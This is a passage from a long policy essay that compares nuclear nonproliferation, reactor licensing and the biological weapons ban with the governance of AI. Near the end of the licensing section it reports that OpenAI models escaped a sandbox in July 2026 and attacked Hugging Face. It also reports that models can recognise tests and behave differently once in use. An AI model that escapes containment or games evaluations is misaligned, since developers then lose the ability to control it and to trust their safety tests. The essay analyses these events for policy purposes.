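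Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspection but hid a weapons programme. Under its basic safeguards agreement, Iraq declared its nuclear material and sites and inspectors checked the declaration, so they had little chance of finding what it left out. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations teams with much wider powers searched the country.

In 1993 the agency began work on new rules, and in 1997 it adopted the model for the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol reports much more about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, where they can sample dust for traces of secret work. If the agency finds nothing suspicious anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material, not only what it declared, is in peaceful use. But the protocol is voluntary, and about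 140 states had it in force when Robichaud wrote. Lyman reports that even the agency's head of safeguards conceded that it could not guarantee finding every hidden site.

In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The government threatened to leave the treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor in return for aid. After that deal collapsed, it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better instruments would not have changed this, because other governments already had the evidence. They had no punishment severe enough to stop the programme without risking a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

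### Why nine states and not twenty-five

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. His warning was conditional, although people often quote it as a forecast that turned out wrong. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful". A warning may fail to come true because it helped to bring about a new policy.

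According to Robichaud, the secret study behind Kennedy's figure named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built it, but the experts of the time wrongly assumed that a country able to build the bomb would do so. About two dozen countries now keep some of the necessary ability in reserve without having built one.

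Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of acquiring the bomb and decided against it. Countries protected by an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union had less need for their own. Export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions made acquiring one harder and riskier. He thinks a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. The norm's effect is harder to show, because governments that obeyed it behaved the same way as governments that never wanted the bomb.

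A 2026 essay carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval gives much less credit to the treaty and the agency. It says South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early programmes under intense American pressure, including promises of protection and threats to withdraw military support. Libya gave in to Britain and the United States. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after returning to democracy, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid was ending. The essay says Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. The strikes cannot fully explain the end of Iraq's programme, because inspectors found a large secret one ten years after Israel bombed the country's reactor in 1981.

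Governments that do not want the bomb have little reason to refuse the treaty, so its members would have a better record than outsiders even if it had no effect. The fact that no state has built a bomb while in the treaty and under full inspection therefore does not settle whether the treaty works. Iraq and Libya are a better test, because both joined and then tried to cheat. Iraq's programme was stopped by war and Libya's by pressure, since inspectors did not find either in time to stop it by themselves.

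Inspection was still useful. It forced both countries to work in secret, which is slower and more expensive, and it gave honest governments a way to reassure their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil, for example, set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Pressure also works better when backed by evidence, which inspectors can provide. Most plausibly, the treaty held back undecided countries, while determined ones stopped only when somebody stronger made them or when their own politics changed.

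Luck helped too. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had nuclear weapons on their soil, and all three gave them up in return for aid and security assurances. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, so the next government to receive such an offer may well hesitate.

### Close calls

Avoiding nuclear war is a separate achievement from limiting the number of nuclear states. The treaty has little to do with avoiding war, because the states most likely to fight a nuclear war were the ones it allowed to keep their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, by Robichaud's count.

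The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came close to war several times. According to the Minval essay, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons Soviet forces already had there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites signaled an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

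These episodes affect how much anyone can conclude from 81 years without nuclear war. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. At 2% a year, it would still be about one in five. The record is therefore compatible with both a system that worked well and a quite dangerous one that avoided war by luck. The close calls are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although catching a false alarm can also be a sign that the precautions worked.

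### The bargain in 2026

Most of the agreements between the nuclear powers are gone. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recounts that the United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons that Russia and the United States could deploy, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, complained in September that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China since the expiry. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also notes that all three countries are trying to modernise their arsenals.

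The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian sites that were under IAEA safeguards. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to improve the review process. The five recognised nuclear states did cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

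The treaty remains in force, and a failed conference does not release anyone from it. Iran is a more serious test because it involves the oldest weakness in the bargain. The treaty permits enrichment for peaceful purposes, and the same centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel. Enriching uranium for a power station takes well over half the work of reaching bomb grade, so a country can get close to a weapon while keeping to the rules. Iran's critics say that it broke them, and the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. But other governments have also seen two nuclear-armed states bomb sites that were open to inspectors. Some may decide that accepting inspection protects them less than they had supposed, which is close to what worried Stalin in 1946.

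### When sharing and inspecting can work

The bargain depended on inspectors being able to weigh the nuclear material, and on a bomb requiring a minimum amount of it. Even so, the agency could not meet its own goal by accounting for the material at a large plutonium plant. Robichaud thinks compute is the closest equivalent for AI, but adds that it is hard to tell whether a cluster of chips is being used for harm or good.

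Suppliers also needed to offer something useful that buyers could not easily get elsewhere. When only a few countries exported reactors and fuel, they could require inspection as a condition of supply. A country that could build its own plants, as India increasingly could, had less reason to accept inspection.

Somebody also had to act on what inspectors found. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish one. In practice, most enforcement came from the United States and, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union. North Korea got the bomb because no country was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

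The rules also improved over time. Robichaud estimates that they took three decades, and shocks such as India's test and the discovery in Iraq, to become reasonably strong. He sees this as a reason not to despair if early AI rules look weak. The delay was tolerable partly because bombs stayed difficult to make throughout those decades, so late rules could still limit their spread.

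## 1954 onward: licensing nuclear power, and what was lost when building slowed

While diplomats argued over how to keep reactors from contributing to bomb programmes, each government that wanted nuclear power had to decide which reactors were safe enough to run. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if they held a federal licence. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed the industry until 1975, when a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing.

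### What an applicant has to prove

A company that wants to run a reactor has to show that the reactor is safe. Under the original American procedure, it needed a construction permit before it built anything and an operating licence before it loaded fuel. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both at once. The applicant must calculate how the plant would respond to each of a list of accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, if a piece of safety equipment also failed. The results must stay within fixed limits. For example, emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C, because hotter metal reacts rapidly with steam and turns brittle.

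Such a list can leave out an accident nobody thought of, so engineers also estimate how often the core would be damaged from any cause. For each chain of failures, they multiply the frequency of the first fault by the chance that each safeguard then fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100, the whole chain happens once in 10 million years. This holds only if the pumps fail independently. If one flood can disable both, the chain may happen far more often.

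The NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes is once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The three best-known accidents wrecked five reactors in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation worldwide, or one every 4,000 years. Most of that operation was outside the United States, so this is not a fair test of American licensing, but it suggests that calculated risks can be unreliable even when engineers understand the machine well.

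### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They misjudged how much water was left and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and researchers have found no clear effect on health. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed an effective warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

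The NRC then tightened its rules on training and control rooms and stationed inspectors at every plant. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, examine each site. INPO shares confidential grades for the plants with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. But INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. Its pressure helped to force out the company's leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987, having found that operators had slept on duty.

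The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test for which the operators had switched off safety systems. In this Soviet design, power could rise as the cooling water boiled away, and inserting the control rods could briefly raise it too. Soviet officials knew about the rod problem from earlier incidents but had not told the operators. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the World Health Organization later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of the radiation. Governments agreed to notify one another of accidents, and in 1989 nuclear plant operators set up a worldwide counterpart to INPO.

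At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and three cores melted. Engineers at the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but the company had not raised its defences. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its hardships, far more than to radiation. Japan's nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and after the accident Japan replaced it with an independent one.

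In all three cases somebody had a warning that did not lead to action. Hatz reports that Ortega, one of the researchers in her review, proposes incident reporting for AI based on nuclear and aviation practice. Developers would decide beforehand which events they must report. This matters because a company can easily persuade itself afterwards that a near miss was not worth mentioning.

### Who pays for an accident

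In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability. Today each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Many other countries make the operator alone liable, whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which supplier to sue.

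The shared pool gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, which is part of why owners take INPO's inspections seriously. But the liability cap is low compared with the possible damage. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) cites an estimate of $330–750 billion for Fukushima over forty years, most of which will fall on Japanese society rather than the company. Japanese law set no cap, but unlimited liability is of little use against a company that cannot pay. The same would apply to an AI developer that caused a catastrophe it could not pay for. Hatz lists work by Trout that examines nuclear liability as a precedent for such cases.

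### Deaths per unit of electricity

Even counting accidents, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than the fuels it competes with. Hannah Ritchie's compilation for Our World in Data divides deaths from accidents and air pollution by the electricity produced, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
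| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure depends on how many deaths are attributed to Chernobyl, and Ritchie's count is low. Some critics of nuclear power have put the eventual toll at up to 60,000. That toll, spread over the roughly 100,000 TWh that reactors have produced, would raise the figure to about 0.6 deaths per TWh, still well below the figure for gas.

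### What Germany lost by closing reactors

Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before Fukushima. Within months of the accident, its government had permanently closed eight of its seventeen reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. To estimate the effect of the closures, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather and fuel prices. They used it to predict each power station's output with and without the closures. The difference is easier to attribute to the closures because political pressure caused them, rather than a change in the plants' economics.

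The closures removed an average of 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh, imports replaced 10 TWh and gas replaced 8 TWh. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They valued each life at $7.9 million, which put the annual cost of the deaths at $8.7 billion, and added $1.8 billion for climate damage and $1.6 billion for more expensive generation. Savings on nuclear waste and accident risk came to $0.2 billion, leaving a net cost of about $12 billion a year.

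Their estimate of deaths is less certain than it looks. As a check, they used readings from pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 km of a plant, which gave $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year at the same value per life. They call this consistent with their main estimate, although it is half as large. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, the final version of the study (Jarvis and the same co-authors, 2022), put the total cost lower, at €3–8 billion a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, gives a much larger figure of 19,200 premature deaths, but it covers all seventeen reactors up to 2023 and assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity. In the 2020 study, hard coal replaced little more than half.

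Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a nuclear disaster would have to be for the closures to be worth their cost as insurance. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have run ten years longer, so the policy cost $12 billion a year for 21 years, or about $250 billion. If an accident on the scale of Fukushima costs $750 billion, the closures break even only if the chance of one over those years is one in three.

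Another study they cite puts the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world at 50% every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors. If its reactors were no safer than average, the chance of an accident there over 21 years was between about 0.4% and 1%. Even at the published study's lowest cost, €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be roughly 10% to break even. An accident in a crowded country might cost more than Fukushima did, but at a 1% chance it would have to cost about $25 trillion, several times Germany's annual output, to offset the cost in the original estimate.

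The closures still had 81% support in a 2015 survey. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) suggests that people can see a nuclear accident and remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Japan's losses were similarly hard to see. Jarvis and colleagues cite research showing that after Japan's reactors closed, electricity prices rose, people used less power, and more of them died in very cold weather.

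### Why new reactors became expensive

Germany shut plants it had already paid for, which is more wasteful than not building new ones. Not building a plant saves the construction cost, so what the United States lost depends on why new plants became so expensive. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply, especially for plants still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident led to new rules, while South Korean costs fell. They concluded that rising costs were not inherent in the technology but depended on national conditions, including regulation and how standardized the designs were. Critics objected that their figures left out interest during construction, which can be a large part of the total cost when a project runs late.

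In a 2020 study of American reactor construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision, and linked about a third of the total increase to safety requirements. Falling productivity on building sites also contributed a great deal. The two studies' explanations overlap, since a rule that changes halfway through a project also idles workers and adds supervision. On either account, looser rules alone would not have made American reactors cheap.

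Timing is another reason to doubt that licensing alone explains the slowdown. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, including those ordered before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than twice the original estimate even though the NRC had approved the design before the main construction began.

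The Trump administration nevertheless targeted licensing. An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on a new reactor and required it to rewrite its rules by November 2026, reconsidering its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The administration also let the Department of Energy approve test reactors without NRC licensing. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had shortened its safety orders for these reactors without public notice. Fixed deadlines could reduce unnecessary delay, but if rushed regulators miss a fault that causes an accident, plants far away could close too, as they did in Germany after Fukushima.

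### Two uses of this history in arguments about AI

In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power. Under that principle, a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and argued that slowing AI would also cause deaths. The German evidence supports one of his points, that excessive caution about a technology can kill people whom nobody counts. But economists could measure that loss because the reactors had run for decades and everyone knew what would replace them. A halt to training more powerful AI would also leave existing models in use, so it is more like not building a new type of reactor than shutting down old ones.

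David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, draws the opposite lesson. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's rules for severe risks. He wants AI laboratories to have enough backup systems and careful planning that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In an interview on WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said government could make this an expectation.

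### Safety cases without a licensing authority

AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case, the main document of reactor licensing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development as well as release. OpenAI went further than most companies had in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make a safety case as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity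 that developers did not design.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that this slows releases. The company's own safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A reactor owner also writes a safety analysis, but the NRC decides whether it is good enough.

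The AI laws now in force mostly require disclosure and risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. Neither the act nor the code requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. Illinois has an AI audit law that brings in an outsider, but an audit works like a licence only if a bad result can block the model.

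In September 2026 leading AI executives also committed at the White House to self-regulation through internal controls and outside analysts. INPO is the obvious precedent, and a fairly encouraging one. But INPO's members shared the costs of one another's accidents and had a regulator that could close their plants. AI companies have no such cost-sharing arrangement, and the United States does not license frontier models, so no American regulator has a licence to withdraw.

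### When the worst accident has no known limit

The calculation for Germany works because the harm from even a terrible reactor accident can be roughly estimated. Chernobyl made a large area uninhabitable, but the damaged reactor could not replicate itself. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson thinks a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. If such a loss of control could kill everyone, a small change in its assumed probability would outweigh every other figure in the calculation, and there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate that probability. This weakens any argument against AI regulation based on the German result, but it does not show that the probability is high or that a particular rule would reduce it.

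A second difference is that engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. This makes reactor licensing hard, though not impossible, to copy for AI. Regulators licensed dozens of reactors before the first full American study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. They compensated for what they did not know with wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and, at first, remote sites.

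The nearest equivalent for AI is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that a model is not supposed to be able to leave. OpenAI's models got out of one in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and set teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Containment is harder here than at a power station because a capable model can search for weaknesses in whatever holds it. Robinson adds that models are getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently once in use, so a developer could pass every test in its safety case and still be wrong about the model. Reactor inspectors have had to watch for operators who hide faults, but not for reactors that behave differently because they are being tested.

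## 1969–2001: a ban on biological weapons without inspection

The nuclear treaty and reactor licensing both rely on inspectors, but the international ban on biological weapons has never had any. These weapons spread living germs or toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The ban grew out of President Richard Nixon's decision, announced on 25 November 1969, that the United States would give up germ weapons and keep only defensive research. The country had been developing germ weapons since the Second World War, and Nixon did not wait for any other country to agree to give them up too.

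### Why Nixon gave them up

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited Fort Detrick, the army's germ-weapons laboratory, while consulting for the American arms control agency in the summer of 1963. At 94, he recalled in Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he had asked a colonel why the army was making anthrax there. The colonel replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, because it suited the United States that few countries could afford nuclear weapons, and it had no interest in showing the others how to make a "super cheap strategic weapon".

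Officials at the arms control agency also warned, in a 1960s paper published by the State Department, that American work on chemical and biological weapons might encourage other countries to acquire them. They saw signs of interest in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. Meselson likewise argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that a country as powerful as the United States could do much to restrain or encourage others.

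The armed services did not much want germ weapons anyway. Meselson told Statecraft that commanders need to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on how many germs it takes to infect a person. The army knew this for tularemia, or rabbit fever, because Seventh-day Adventists who objected to combat had volunteered to be infected and then treated. Even so, he said, the air force did not buy the weapon. He doubted that the army had ever formally adopted any germ weapon, but that goes too far, because it had stocks to destroy in 1971 and 1972. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from the air could infect people across a wide area. The military doubted that germ weapons were reliable enough to be worth having when the country already had nuclear ones.

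The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the declassified papers, shows that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the review and wanted officials to treat chemical and biological weapons as separate subjects. In October 1969 a White House group sent the first options paper back for changes, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019). The revised paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, wrongly stated that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, and American officials had protected the scientists responsible from prosecution in return for their data.

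Nixon's advisers gave two main reasons for stopping. The United States had more reliable ways to meet its military needs, and it could hardly persuade others to do without germ weapons while making its own. Nixon also faced growing public criticism of the programme, fuelled by the Vietnam War, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He adopted Laird's separation in the formal order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), and renamed the germ-warfare effort the "Biological Research Program".

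It is hard to say how much Meselson's argument mattered. He was a friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and wrote papers for him. In the interview he called his case irrefutable. But in a 1978 letter to the physicist Freeman Dyson, now in the Meselson Archive, he wrote that he did not know that he had persuaded Kissinger of anything, and thought Nixon had decided largely on his own. The letter was written much closer to the events than the interview, but Meselson had a reason to be modest in it. Some old Chemical Corps officers were complaining that Kissinger had kept military arguments from the president, and Meselson did not want to encourage them.

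Meselson's influence is clearer in the decision on toxins, whose status Nixon's announcement had left in doubt. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and the State Department wanted to renounce them. Kissinger suggested a compromise under which the army could have chemically synthesized toxins but not ones produced by bacteria. This would have been almost impossible to enforce, because a toxin found on a battlefield gives little clue to how it was made. In *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970), Meselson argued for treating all toxins as biological weapons, and Nixon agreed in February 1970.

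### A rule about purpose

Britain had already proposed a treaty. With American and then Soviet support, it became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons in war, and many countries had kept the right to use them in retaliation. The convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring them.

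The Biological Weapons Convention covers any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than a list of specific germs. It also covers equipment designed to deliver them in war. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify keeping a tonne. The convention does not list research among the banned activities, so medical and defensive work stayed lawful.

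Because the rule depends on purpose, it applies even to germs that nobody had imagined in 1972. But somebody has to judge the purpose. The convention sets no figure comparable to the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use, and it created no inspectorate. A country that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

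### Why a vaccine plant is hard to inspect

The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on does not work for germs, because germs multiply. If bacteria divide once an hour and have enough food, they multiply about a millionfold (2²⁰) in twenty hours, turning a milligram into a kilogram. An inspector who confirmed that every declared vial was in its freezer would have learned almost nothing about how much of the germ existed elsewhere.

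Equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a vaccine maker may grow a dangerous germ in large tanks behind sealed doors, as a weapons maker would. Staff can sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrive, and a country may not need a stockpile if it can start production when war is near.

Inspectors can still look for evidence that does not fit the official explanation. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq said that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But those inspectors worked for years in a defeated country, with powers that no government would accept in an ordinary treaty.

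### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that made real medicines and vaccines but also developed germ weapons. Biopreparat had 30,000 or more employees at about 40 sites, according to estimates based largely on former officials' accounts. The military also had its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, which the treaty gave them no way to check.

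In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, but American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Meselson, who was advising the American government, came to think the Soviet explanation was plausible.

He could not investigate until 1992, when Russia let his team visit. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team interviewed families and used gravestones and an official list of victims. It identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team then mapped where the patients had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip, about 4 km long, running south from the laboratory, and animals had died in villages along the same line up to 50 km away. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction that day.

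Infected meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind. Two Russian pathologists had also secretly kept autopsy tissue, which showed that the victims had breathed in the germ. In their 1994 paper in *Science*, Meselson and his colleagues estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, and Russia admitted that the weapons programme had continued after the treaty came into force. The best evidence about Biopreparat had come from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left very suspicious, but their hosts had offered an innocent explanation for almost everything. Russia later agreed to more visits but never opened its main military laboratories.

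### The protocol that failed in 2001, and the talks in 2026

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol to add inspection to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international body would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. The talks ended that year.

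Meselson blames the American drug industry's lobby, which he thinks opposed factory visits without asking the companies. He told Statecraft that Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, said he would have welcomed visits to factories, though not to research laboratories. This is weak evidence of what the industry wanted, because Vagelos had retired from Merck in 1994, well before the United States pulled out, and Meselson remembers the lobby as brand new when it dated from 1958. The exception for research laboratories also matters, because a new weapon would begin there.

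He concedes part of the American case, that a demonstrably useless inspection system might do harm by advertising how easy it was to cheat. But he thinks a ban without inspection is still worth having, for a reason he learned from a Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to consider a secret weapons programme, the treaty lets someone from the foreign ministry ask what will happen if other countries find out. That may have stopped governments that were only mildly interested, but it did not stop the Soviet Union.

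The treaty still has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's task includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026), but it can act only by consensus. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft report at earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Exporting and importing countries also disagreed about controls on sales of biological equipment, as they have for decades.

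By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text. But the verification passages mostly settle what a further group would discuss, so inspection is further off than that figure suggests. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027.

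### Giving up a weapon that governments want

Nixon's decision shows that a government can abandon a whole class of weapons even while a rival keeps it. The computer scientist Bill Joy and Dyson later cited it in arguments about giving up dangerous research. But the United States gave up something its armed forces hardly wanted. Meselson had seen the advantage of acting early, saying in remarks from about 1963, which Dyson (2005) found among his own papers, that no powerful link yet existed between national wealth and military biology and that he wanted to keep one from developing.

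For AI that link already exists, and governments are protecting the military uses they value. In November 2026, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that a week of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, but no commitment to binding rules. Russia and the United States, both leading developers of such weapons, wanted fewer restrictions.

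Meselson's argument about cheap weapons may transfer to AI better than the example of renunciation does. A country that leads in AI has good reason not to release a model that would help a small group make a biological weapon, whatever its rivals do. But the argument applies only to abilities the country is happy for nobody to have, so it gives a government no reason to give up the general-purpose model, which it wants for its economy and military.

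The Soviet violation is therefore the better guide to a ban on harmful AI. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme for years in a factory that made vaccines, and a company could hide a forbidden use of AI in an ordinary AI system at least as easily. AI is easier to check in one respect, because advanced chips are scarce while fermentation tanks are common. But once somebody has copied a model's weights, inspectors would find them about as hard to track as a germ.

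### Can research be left alone?

The convention is the best historical support for the claim that controls should apply to the use of a technology rather than to research. It outlawed biological weapons without stopping biologists from making vaccines and studying dangerous germs, so the ban did not sacrifice half a century of medical benefits. The feared spread of biological weapons has not happened, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit, although governments that had little use for these weapons would have gone without them anyway.

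In 1925 governments banned only the use of biological weapons, and that rule proved too weak. The convention bans developing and possessing them, but the research it permits still causes problems. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study defences against it. Some arms control specialists thought this broke the treaty, but the government said it did not. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender got both the anthrax and his skills from lawful research. Biologists have since argued for limits on some kinds of virus research.

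A rule about purpose also does little to prevent accidents. If Sverdlovsk had been a vaccine laboratory, the leak could have killed as many people without anyone breaking the convention. This is a bigger problem for AI, which might do harm that nobody who built or used it intended. A ban on hostile use would not cover such harm, so any rule meant to prevent it would have to apply while developers were still building and testing the system.

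## 1974–1982: biologists pause gene splicing and then resume it

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to move genes between species, but could not tell whether the organisms they made would be dangerous. An accident could happen in the laboratory long before anyone had a product, so a rule had to cover the experiments.

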